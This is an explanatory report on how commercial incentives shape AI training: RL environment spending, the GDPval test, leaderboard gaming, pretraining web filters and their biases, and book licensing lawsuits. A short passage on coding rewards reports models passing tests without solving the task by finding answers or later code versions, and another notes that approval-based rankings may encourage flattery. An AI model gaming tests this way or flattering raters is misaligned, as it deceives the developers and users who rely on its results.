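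Estimates of spending on RL environments alone vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. That figure was only under discussion, so it is weaker evidence than signed contracts would be. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC estimated that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Either amount is small compared with the $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

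Most of the purchases are for coding and office work. Kourabi and Patel found that demand is highest for coding environments, and they believe it has led buyers to acquire failed start-ups just for their private code. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the fastest growth in "enterprise workflows", such as filing expense reports, preparing slides or updating customer records.

Laboratories seem to be investing in office work before it brings in much revenue. Rijo reports that Anthropic had 11,900 customers above the $100,000 mark, but that business users who did not write code brought in less than $75 a month each on average. Anthropic also told investors that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, had gained users faster than its coding agent had at the same stage. A firm that expects this market to grow has good reason to pay for office tasks while revenue from office workers is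 still low.

### A test built from paid occupations

OpenAI has also built a test around paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work. Kourabi and Patel's examples include preparing a tax return for an invented person, making slides for a holiday resort and editing a commercial from stock footage.

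In one test, experts judge whether a model's work is better than, as good as, or worse than a human professional's. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that GPT-5.2, then the best model on this test, matched or beat the professional about 71% of the time.

Earlier tests mostly used academic questions, often multiple-choice, while GDPval's tasks are closer to what people do at work. But choosing occupations by their contribution to GDP makes market value the measure of importance. Unpaid care for a sick relative adds nothing to GDP, so it can't enter the sample, however much a model could help with it. Kourabi and Patel also criticise the test for favouring unusually specific digital tasks.

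OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from paid occupations. This gives developers a reason to train for those occupations, since they choose data and training methods that raise test scores, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. OpenAI could have built GDPval without sales in mind, because anyone who wants to forecast AI's effect on jobs needs a test of paid work. But Patwardhan and colleagues also studied whether a model with human oversight could do the tasks more cheaply and quickly than an expert alone, which is closer to what a customer would ask.

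### Does code lead because it pays or because it is easy to grade?

Coding might dominate for the technical reason that programmers routinely write tests for their own software, and these tests can be used to grade a model's work. Millions of programs with their tests are available on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that automatically converts this material into training tasks. It started with 450,000 proposed changes to programs and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's change, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and the change broke nothing else. This left 21,336 tasks with working graders, and no expert had to write any of them. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

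Ease of grading doesn't seem to be the only factor that decides which tasks laboratories train models on. A mathematical problem with a known answer is easy to grade and needs no simulated computer, and laboratories began with mathematics and code. Yet one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics "might be shrinking". This is thin evidence, and any decline may have a technical cause, since another interviewee observed that practice in mathematics doesn't improve other abilities as much.

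Office work is better evidence that expected revenue affects which tasks laboratories choose. There was no large stock of office tasks, such as expense reports, with automatic graders, so laboratories pay to have the applications copied and the rubrics written. The resulting training environments are often poor, and one researcher complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments", but laboratories keep buying them. The founder of an environment company explained that laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". On this account, tasks that are easy to grade are cheaper to train on, and laboratories will pay to make other tasks gradable when they expect those tasks to bring in revenue.

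A laboratory might also want models that code well for its own use. AI researchers write a lot of software, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. A non-profit with the same ambition would train for coding too. Ai2, which has no customers, rewarded Olmo 3 for mathematics and coding tasks but not for work with spreadsheets or customer databases. Its budget may explain part of the difference, because mathematics and coding tasks are cheaper than office tasks. Still, the comparison suggests that commercial goals explain the turn to office work better than they explain the emphasis on code.

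Ease of grading also affects what a model learns within a field. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs will pass a set of tests, but that some reflect better engineering decisions than others. A reward for passing the tests does not favor the better designs. A customer will soon notice a program that fails, but may take months to discover that it is hard to maintain. A model may even pass without solving the problem, since models have found answers by searching for them or by looking up later versions of the program. Interviewees named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality in a training environment.

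### Competing for a place in the rankings

Few buyers can test dozens of models themselves, so a high place in a public ranking is valuable advertising. Chatbot Arena became the best-known ranking of chatbots. Its users see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of developers could privately test several versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and withhold the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

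Private testing helps a developer find its best version, but choosing the highest score also favours lucky results. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and chance in the voting gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the versions' true level. If the company publishes only that score, its model will look better than a rival's equally good model that was tested only once.

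Companies also learn from the questions and votes that users submit to Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%. In an experiment, training on a limited amount of extra data from the site improved a model's results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions. This shows that developers can train for the site's ranking, but not that the training makes a model more useful elsewhere.

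LMArena, which ran the ranking, rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that every developer could submit models for testing and that a company did not wrong its competitors by submitting more of them. Equal access would answer a complaint about favouritism, but developers that test more models would still have the advantage of picking the best of many scores, and Meta can afford to build 27 versions more easily than a university can. Publishing the result of every private test would remove most of that advantage.

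The ranking also measures approval, so training for it may encourage flattery in the same way as training on thumbs-up ratings. A laboratory without revenue might still seek a high rank to attract researchers and donors. Companies can also hope that a high rank will bring sales, and the larger ones have the means to pursue it.

### Famous problems as benchmarks

In 2026 companies also began to compete by solving famous problems in mathematics. As publicity, a solution has an advantage over a high ranking because people who have never heard of Chatbot Arena can understand that a model has solved a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for a century.

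In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, argued that AI companies' push to solve problems "as a benchmark" harms mathematics, whose main aim is understanding. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They published the declaration on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

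The medallists' argument is a version of Goodhart's law. Until recently, solving a famous problem almost always required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until students could learn it from a textbook. A solution was therefore a good sign that understanding had advanced. It is a less reliable sign now that an AI system can produce one without anyone going through that process. The medallists also fear for the training of young mathematicians, who develop their skills by working on problems that AI can now solve.

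They also complain that companies often rush to announce results before anyone has written them up properly, identified the new methods or credited earlier work. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, had made a related point in June in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026). He wrote that industry publicity, which the media often repeat uncritically, gives people a distorted picture of what mathematics is for.

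Tao signed even though he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier. He now described companies as racing to build powerful, autonomous systems whether or not society benefits from them.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a dissenting reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind. Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Groups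 of mathematicians could interpret the work of AI systems in the same way.

Nguyen's example supports part of his case, since mathematicians do accept proofs that no individual has mastered. But people wrote the proof in his example over decades, and many of them understood large parts of it as they went. If AI produces proofs much faster than people can study them, human understanding of them will depend on whether anyone has the time and motive to work through them.

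The declaration gives no direct evidence of the companies' motives, and commerce can't be the whole explanation. Mathematicians have long honoured whoever solves a famous problem, so a laboratory with no revenue might well have tried the same problems. Competition better explains the haste, because the first company to announce a solution gets most of the publicity and gains much less from the slow work of explaining the proof.

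## Who decides which web pages a model learns from?

Benchmarks also influence pretraining, because developers use them to decide which text to keep. Most pretraining text comes from the web, and a page must pass a series of filters before a model learns from it. Developers borrow many of the filtering criteria from one another, and a few come from people who weren't thinking about language models.

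### One page's route into a training set

Suppose a student at a small rural high school in the United States writes a short article for the school newspaper's website about a new sex education course. (The example is invented, and developers vary the order of the steps.)

The article first has to get into a crawl, a collection of web pages that a program has downloaded. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Most other developers who disclose their sources use Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30, or 64%, were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl, and the developers of some others disclosed too little to tell. *Web Crawler Restrictions,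 AI Training Datasets* (2025) still describes the archive as central to most AI training.

Common Crawl can't download everything. In August 2023 its database held 25 billion addresses, and each monthly crawl covered three to five billion. It chooses among them mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily someone could reach a domain by following links from other domains. In its standard form, the score of a domain v is

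H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

where d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain u to v, and Σ adds up the results over all other domains. If ten domains link directly to a site and another twenty reach it in two steps, they contribute 10 + 20/2 = 20. A domain with a high score is more likely to enter a crawl and contributes more pages to it. Few sites link to a school newspaper, so the crawler may take only a handful of its articles, or none.

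Common Crawl adopted this measure because it keeps out spam better than the alternatives. Gil Elbaz, who had worked at Google, founded the organisation to give researchers and small companies the kind of data that only large search engines had, not to train language models. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack interviewed the director and the main engineer, who deny that the archive is a copy of the internet. Common Crawl's servers are in the United States, for example, so multilingual sites tend to send them the English version. The staff try to keep out spam but deliberately leave in other objectionable pages, because someone studying hate speech would need them. Common Crawl had one employee around the time OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and says it now has about 18. The Elbaz family's foundation is its main funder.

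If the crawler does download the article, developers have to separate its text from the menus and advertisements around it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how the company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a public set of 15 trillion tokens. They found that Common Crawl's plain text contained too much menu text, so they extracted the text again from the raw pages, and models trained on the result scored higher. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found that two extraction tools gave similar scores and picked the one that ran eight times faster.

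A language filter comes next. FineWeb's developers kept pages that scored at least 0.65 on a classifier for English. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report that Google had required a probability of at least 0.99 for C4, its widely reused dataset made from a single crawl in April 2019. A threshold this strict could exclude pages that mix languages or use a dialect the classifier doesn't recognise well.

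Blocklists remove pages by address or by wording. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a list of adult sites that schools normally use to control internet access. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes thresholds so strict that they blocked many harmless sites, which the developers accepted in order to reduce harmful behaviour in the models. The student's article would probably get past a list of addresses, but C4's developers discarded every page that contained any word from a list that includes "sex".

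Developers use rules about a page's form to remove pages that look like spam or junk. Many, including FineWeb's, discard pages that repeat too many lines or phrases, using rules that Google's DeepMind wrote for an earlier model. C4's developers dropped lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark and pages that contained a curly bracket, which is common in code.

A quality classifier scores each web page by how closely it resembles a reference collection that the developer considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI's reference collection included Wikipedia, books and web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes, so Reddit users unknowingly helped set the standard.

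Deduplication removes copies. FineWeb's developers broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and computed 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If s is the share of their combined five-word runs that both documents contain, each fingerprint matches with probability s, so the chance of catching the pair is

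1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5% when the documents share half their runs, 77% when they share three-quarters, and 92% when they share four-fifths.

Penedo's team first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, which deleted up to 90% of the data in the oldest ones. To their surprise, a model trained on the data left from a 2013 crawl did worse than one trained on the deleted data, because the remaining data contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then removed duplicates only within each crawl instead. A page that stays online for years on a well-linked site can therefore appear in FineWeb many times, so Common Crawl's ranking affects both whether and how often a page appears in the training data.

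Finally, the developer decides how much weight each source gets in the training mix. Dodge and colleagues note that filtered Common Crawl pages made up more than 80% of the tokens OpenAI had gathered for GPT-3, but only 60% of the mix. OpenAI gave smaller sources, such as Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit, a larger share of the mix than they had of the gathered tokens.

### Whose pages a list of bad words removed

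The word list used to filter C4 came from Shutterstock, a stock image company. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that the company used the list to filter suggestions from its search box and recommendation engine. The company chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and called the results subjective. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the list's online repository to March 2012, seven years before Google's researchers used the list.

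Shutterstock had a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing search suggestions, and little to lose if its list of blocked words was too broad. Customers could still type a harmless word that the list kept out of the suggestions, but when the same list is used to filter C4, every document containing that word is removed.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the list to find out what it had removed. This version had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in C4. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. A long document is more likely to contain at least one listed word, so the rule removes long texts more often, whatever their subject.

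The team then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by their vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Words for sexual orientation were more likely to appear in removed documents than words for race, religion or gender. When the team read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", it judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore material that Google had meant to exclude, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

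Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect, using an existing statistical model trained on 60 million tweets from known places in the United States. The word list removed 42% of the documents that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. One reason is that some listed words are ordinary or affectionate in one community and offensive in another. The exact rates are uncertain because a model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, for instance by mistaking profane pages by other writers for African American English.

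Even if the rates are right, the list doesn't explain most of the scarcity of African American English in C4. Documents in this dialect made up only 0.07% of the finished dataset, and the team's figures imply that restoring everything the list removed would have raised the share to only about 0.11%. The rest of the shortage must come from the crawl, earlier steps such as the strict language filter, the dialect model's errors, or how little of the web is written in this dialect.

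### Whose writing a classifier prefers

A year later, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) audited the classifier OpenAI had used for GPT-3. OpenAI had described the method but not released the software, so the team built a copy. They trained it to distinguish 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from 240 million words of random Common Crawl text, and it was 92% accurate. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suited the audit because they cover similar subjects everywhere, and a school's address shows what sort of area it serves.

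Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. In a regression on 968 schools, the average score was one percentage point higher where the urban share of the population was 14 points higher, the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, homes were worth twice as much, or the school had about four times as many students.

Each effect is small, but they add up. The regression predicts an average score about 11 points lower for one school than another if its county is 80 percentage points more rural, the share of local adults with degrees is 40 percentage points lower, local homes are worth a quarter as much, and the school has a quarter as many students. Still, the measured features of schools and their areas explained only 14% of the variation in average scores between schools.

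Subject matter affected scores more than geography did. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points, while doubling the length raised it by nine. The classifier tends to give lower scores to short, personal articles on subjects such as a school course.

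The scores didn't track other ideas of quality either. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For essays from an English-language exam, the classifier's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. When the question was whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, essays scored dozens of points higher than essays on most other questions. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels.

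This audit shows that a dataset can favour certain writers without anyone choosing that. It measured scores, not the behaviour of a finished model, so it doesn't show how much the preference changed GPT-3. OpenAI's filter also kept some low-scoring pages at random, so a low score didn't always exclude a page.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, help to explain why such classifiers have odd tastes. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

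s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is how likely the document is to occur in the reference collection and p_web(x) how likely it is to occur in ordinary web text. Suppose document A has likelihoods of 4 and 8, in arbitrary units, and document B has 2 and 1. A is more typical of the reference collection, but it scores 0.33 while B scores 0.67, because B is so unlike ordinary web text. A page can thus lose points just for resembling what most people write online.

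Developers keep using these classifiers because they raise test scores. When Nait Saada's team trained models of 350 million parameters on more and more strictly selected text, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, and it rose most when ARC-Easy itself was the reference collection. But for most reference collections, very strict selection made the models worse at predicting the collection's own text.

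### How benchmarks come to define quality

Newer developers usually choose filters by experiment rather than by debating what good writing is. They train two otherwise identical small models, one on data with the filter applied and one on data without it, and keep the filter if it raises the scores. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models this way, using about 80,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Most filter tests used models with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 28 billion tokens.

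The FineWeb team noticed that models trained on C4 beat theirs on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description. They tried C4's filtering rules one at a time and found that dropping lines without final punctuation helped most, but it also removed about 30% of the text. The other rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%, so the team adopted those and designed replacements for the punctuation rule. The punctuation rule would have deleted most lines of many poems, but that was not why the team rejected it, since nobody had tested the effect on poetry.

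The search depends on results from small models reliably predicting those from large ones. Li and colleagues tested this in a project involving universities, Ai2, Apple and Toyota's research institute. They gathered 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, ran 416 experiments and judged each dataset by up to 53 tests. When they ranked ten datasets using models with 412 million parameters, the results correlated at 0.84 with those from models with 6.9 billion. Using models with 2.8 billion parameters raised that correlation to 0.98. They also found that people's judgements of a document's quality did little to predict whether it would help a model. These results give developers good reason to trust the tests over their own taste, provided the tests cover what they want a model to do.

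Cost limits what the tests can cover. Penedo and colleagues chose eight tests on which small models already beat random guessing, improve steadily and give consistent results. The tests are mostly multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and common sense. *RedPajama* (2024) compared filters using models of 468 million parameters and found that many tests were too hard for models of that size to reveal differences between datasets. *GneissWeb* (2025) evaluated individual filters on eight "high-signal" tasks to save computing power.

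"Quality" in this work therefore means usefulness for answering the questions that a small, cheap model can answer. Text that teaches a model about a rural county, or about how people there talk, doesn't count towards quality unless it also helps with those questions. This data-selection objective is incomplete in the sense that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, so a benchmark-driven search can discard such text even if no one dislikes it.

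### Choosing text for a shopping business

Most of these choices have no obvious link to a firm's revenue, but some made for Compass-v2, a model from the online shopping company Shopee, clearly do. *Compass-v2 Technical Report* (Maria, 2025) says that the developers collected extra text in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay, Tagalog and Portuguese "to support our businesses in Southeast Asia and South America". They also designed the tokenizer, the tool that splits text into tokens, to use fewer tokens for the Southeast Asian languages, which makes the model cheaper to run in them.

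The training data include hundreds of billions of tokens about online shopping, probably between 2% and 8% of the 12 trillion total. Some came from Shopee's own platform, including product searches, reviews, descriptions and chats, and the developers generated more with AI. Shopee uses the model for search, recommendations and live-streamed sales, and Maria reports that it has increased the share of visitors who buy.

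Commercial selection can help speakers of the languages it favours. Large developers had paid little attention to Thai and Malay, and Shopee had a business reason to do better. But a shopping company would have no such reason to support a language whose speakers have little money to spend.

Shopee chose which languages and sources to add based on its business aims, but it chose among English pages as other developers did, by scores on public benchmarks. Its developers trained models of 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens from each candidate dataset and compared them on eight public tests, nearly the same ones that Hugging Face had used. Models trained on Shopee's own selection averaged 64.0%, against 62.9% for those trained on the best-known dataset from Li and colleagues' project. The developers also found that removing more duplicates lowered the average, so they left some in.

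### Does a model need the filters at all?

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) challenge the assumption behind all this work. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Li and colleagues' collection and made five filtered versions of it. The table shows how much of the sample each filter kept.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2% |
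| Limits on repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb: these three and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They then trained models of different sizes on each version until training stopped helping or they ran out of computing power. With little computation, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on it than on any filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions.

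When the team added documents with their words in random order, even these improved the large model with 330 million parameters in most cases, presumably because it still learned which words occur together. False statements should do more damage, since a model repeatedly trained on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the error. But when the team had another AI model check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

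The lesson for developers depends heavily on scale. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate how much computation the full 240 trillion tokens would need before the unfiltered text gave better results. Two methods both gave about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the team's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest pretraining runs. If the largest runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach that threshold in a little under five years, but in a forecast that the team cites, they reach only 10²⁹ by 2030. The estimate could also be far off, because it extrapolates a trend from 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger.

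The team mainly measured how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu (an educational selection from FineWeb) and Cosmopedia, a collection of AI-written text. The result is more impressive because all three are curated, and unfiltered training still did better at predicting the sort of text that filters favour. But these sets can't show whether the models also got better at predicting the writing that filters remove. C4 contains hardly any African American English, for example, so getting better at predicting it would barely change the score. The experiments also didn't test whether models trained on unfiltered text write more abusive replies.

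If the result holds at commercial scale, strict filtering is partly a response to the cost of computing. Training a trillion-parameter model once on all 240 trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly three times as many as the largest training runs. It makes sense for a developer who can afford to train on only part of the web to choose the pages that improve the model fastest. With a larger budget, pages that improve the model only slightly would still be worth including.

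Mohri and colleagues' smaller models needed far more training before they benefited from unfiltered text, if they ever did. A firm that keeps its model small to save on running costs therefore has an extra reason to filter strictly, even if it could pay for the computation to train on everything.

### Non-profits use the same filters

A developer without revenue would probably have filtered web pages in much the same way. The non-profit research group EleutherAI built a public dataset called the Pile, using a classifier that favoured pages resembling those popular on Reddit. EleutherAI set the classifier's threshold to get the amount of text it needed. BigScience, an international research collaboration, filtered its web text with rules of thumb, and Ai2 borrowed rules from C4 and DeepMind for its dataset Dolma. None of these groups was trying to sell a chatbot, but they all had limited computing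 power and had to deal with large amounts of spam on the web.

As with Olmo 3, the non-profits' choices depended partly on the companies'. Baack reports that BigScience included Common Crawl partly because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. Once a few influential developers had adopted a source or a filter, others had a reason to use it even if they didn't think it was the best.

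Commercial goals explain why developers keep their filters secret better than they explain the filters themselves. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 because Google had published the dataset's filtering rules, and Gururangan and colleagues could copy GPT-3's classifier because OpenAI had described it. Penedo and colleagues now describe developers' data selection methods as closely guarded trade secrets.

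## How do licences, lawsuits and access to users decide whose data are used?

Developers can only filter text they already have. They crawl it from the open web, buy or license it, collect it from their own users, or generate it with models.

| Source | Main cost | Main legal risk in the United States | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Crawling and filtering, so very little per page | Copyright claims, which courts have not settled | Pages whose owners don't block crawlers |
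| Purchases and licences | The price, plus the work of negotiating | Low, if the seller holds the rights | Large collections with a single owner |
| The firm's own users | Almost nothing once people use the product | Breaking privacy law or promises to users | People who use the product and leave its settings alone |
| Text generated by models | Computing power | Breaking another developer's terms, if its model wrote the text | Tasks and styles that existing models already handle well |

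Generated text still depends on the other three sources, because the model that writes it had to learn from somebody's writing first.

### How two companies got their books

Lawsuits by authors forced Anthropic and Meta to disclose how they had weighed these options. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had become convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a top model. Customers wanted Claude to write as well as good authors do, so the company's engineers came to value books with prose an editor would approve of. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained Claude without books, but only by spending more on staff writers, engineers to improve poor examples of writing, and computing.

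In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting them lawfully. As legal worries grew, the company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. He bought millions of printed books instead, many of them second-hand copies, whose sale earns authors nothing. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

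Meta tried to license books for AI training, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), by Judge Vince Chhabria. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Some publishers ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price. The right to license books for AI training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers, and no organisation could license the authors' books collectively.

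Meta downloaded LibGen, a pirate library, in October 2022 to find out whether its books were useful for training, and planned to license similar books if they were. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the pirated copies. It then confirmed that LibGen contained most of what certain publishers had to offer, and stopped negotiating licences.

The work of negotiating licences deterred both companies, apart from any fee. If each contract took $1,000 of staff time (an invented figure), separate agreements for half a million books would cost $500 million before paying any authors. A developer without revenue would face the same obstacle, and at least one also used pirated books. EleutherAI's public dataset, the Pile, included Books3, the first pirated collection that Anthropic downloaded.

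### Who receives the licence fees?

Licensing is much easier when one owner controls a large collection. Reddit can license millions of people's posts with a single contract, because users grant it the necessary rights when they join. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. That month Reddit disclosed that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years.

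The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's five-year agreement with the Journal's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million, including credits for OpenAI's products. The stock image company Shutterstock earned $104 million from licences to AI developers in 2023, according to Bloomberg.

Contracts determine how much of this money reaches the people who made the material. Reddit's users get no share of the licence fees. Newspapers' staff journalists usually don't own their articles, so their employer decides whether to share the money. Shutterstock pays photographers from a fund when it licenses datasets that contain their images. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors half of a $5,000 fee for the use of a book in training for three years, and let them refuse.

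### Websites that refuse crawlers

A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away with robots.txt, a small file that lists which programs may collect which pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) measured how widely such requests had spread. In less than a year, owners had closed off about 5% of the tokens in the C4 training dataset, and more than 28% of those from its most actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for about 45% of C4.

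Longpre's team expected developers who respected these refusals to end up with less news, fewer forum posts and older text. The file also offers no standard way to allow only non-commercial AI, so an owner who wants to keep companies out may shut out university researchers as well.

Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, and several developers have been accused of letting theirs do so. Some website owners therefore use technical barriers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawler operators for each page.

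When a website blocks crawlers, developers keep the copies they have already made, so the block harms a firm that crawled the site in 2022 less than it harms a newcomer. Newcomers can get some old pages from Common Crawl's public archive, but not recent ones.

### What American courts have decided

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to be fair.

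In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use. He compared training to a person reading widely and then writing something new, and stressed that the authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He assumed that AI would produce a flood of competing books, but thought copyright law was no more concerned with this than with competition from schoolchildren who learn to write well. He also held that authors had no legal right to a market in training licences, even if one could develop.

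Alsup also ruled that scanning the printed books was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought. But he did not extend that protection to the pirated library. Anthropic could have bought those books, and it kept them even after deciding not to train on them.

Anthropic settled the case over the pirated copies before trial. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. Authors won't receive all of this money, since publishers often take a share and the lawyers' fees come out of the same fund. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark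 $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

Together, the ruling and the settlement changed the relative prices of pirated, scanned and licensed books. Suppose buying and scanning a second-hand copy costs $15 (another invented figure). A pirated copy is then cheaper only if the chance of later having to pay $3,000 for it is below 0.5%. A licence became harder to justify, because at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 it costs over 300 times as much as the scan, and under Alsup's reasoning the developer doesn't need it. Buying and scanning works only for text sold on paper, so it doesn't help a developer who wants recent forum posts.

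Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same court. Meta won as well, but Chhabria warned that training on copyrighted work without permission will probably be illegal in most cases. He was mainly concerned about "market dilution", in which a model trained on books can produce endless similar ones that take readers from the originals without copying them. He expected the harm to vary by genre. AI-written books might take many readers from ordinary romances or lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson, but few from *The Catcher in the Rye*.

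The thirteen authors who sued Meta lost because they offered no evidence of dilution. Like Alsup, Chhabria rejected their claim that they were entitled to a market in training licences. But he thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one, because one person with a chatbot can produce countless competing works with very little effort. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, adds that Chhabria did not accept Meta's argument that making developers pay would be against the public interest.

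If other courts adopt Chhabria's view, licences will be worth most for the kinds of writing that models can most easily replace. Firms would then have a reason to pay for romances and magazine articles before classic novels.

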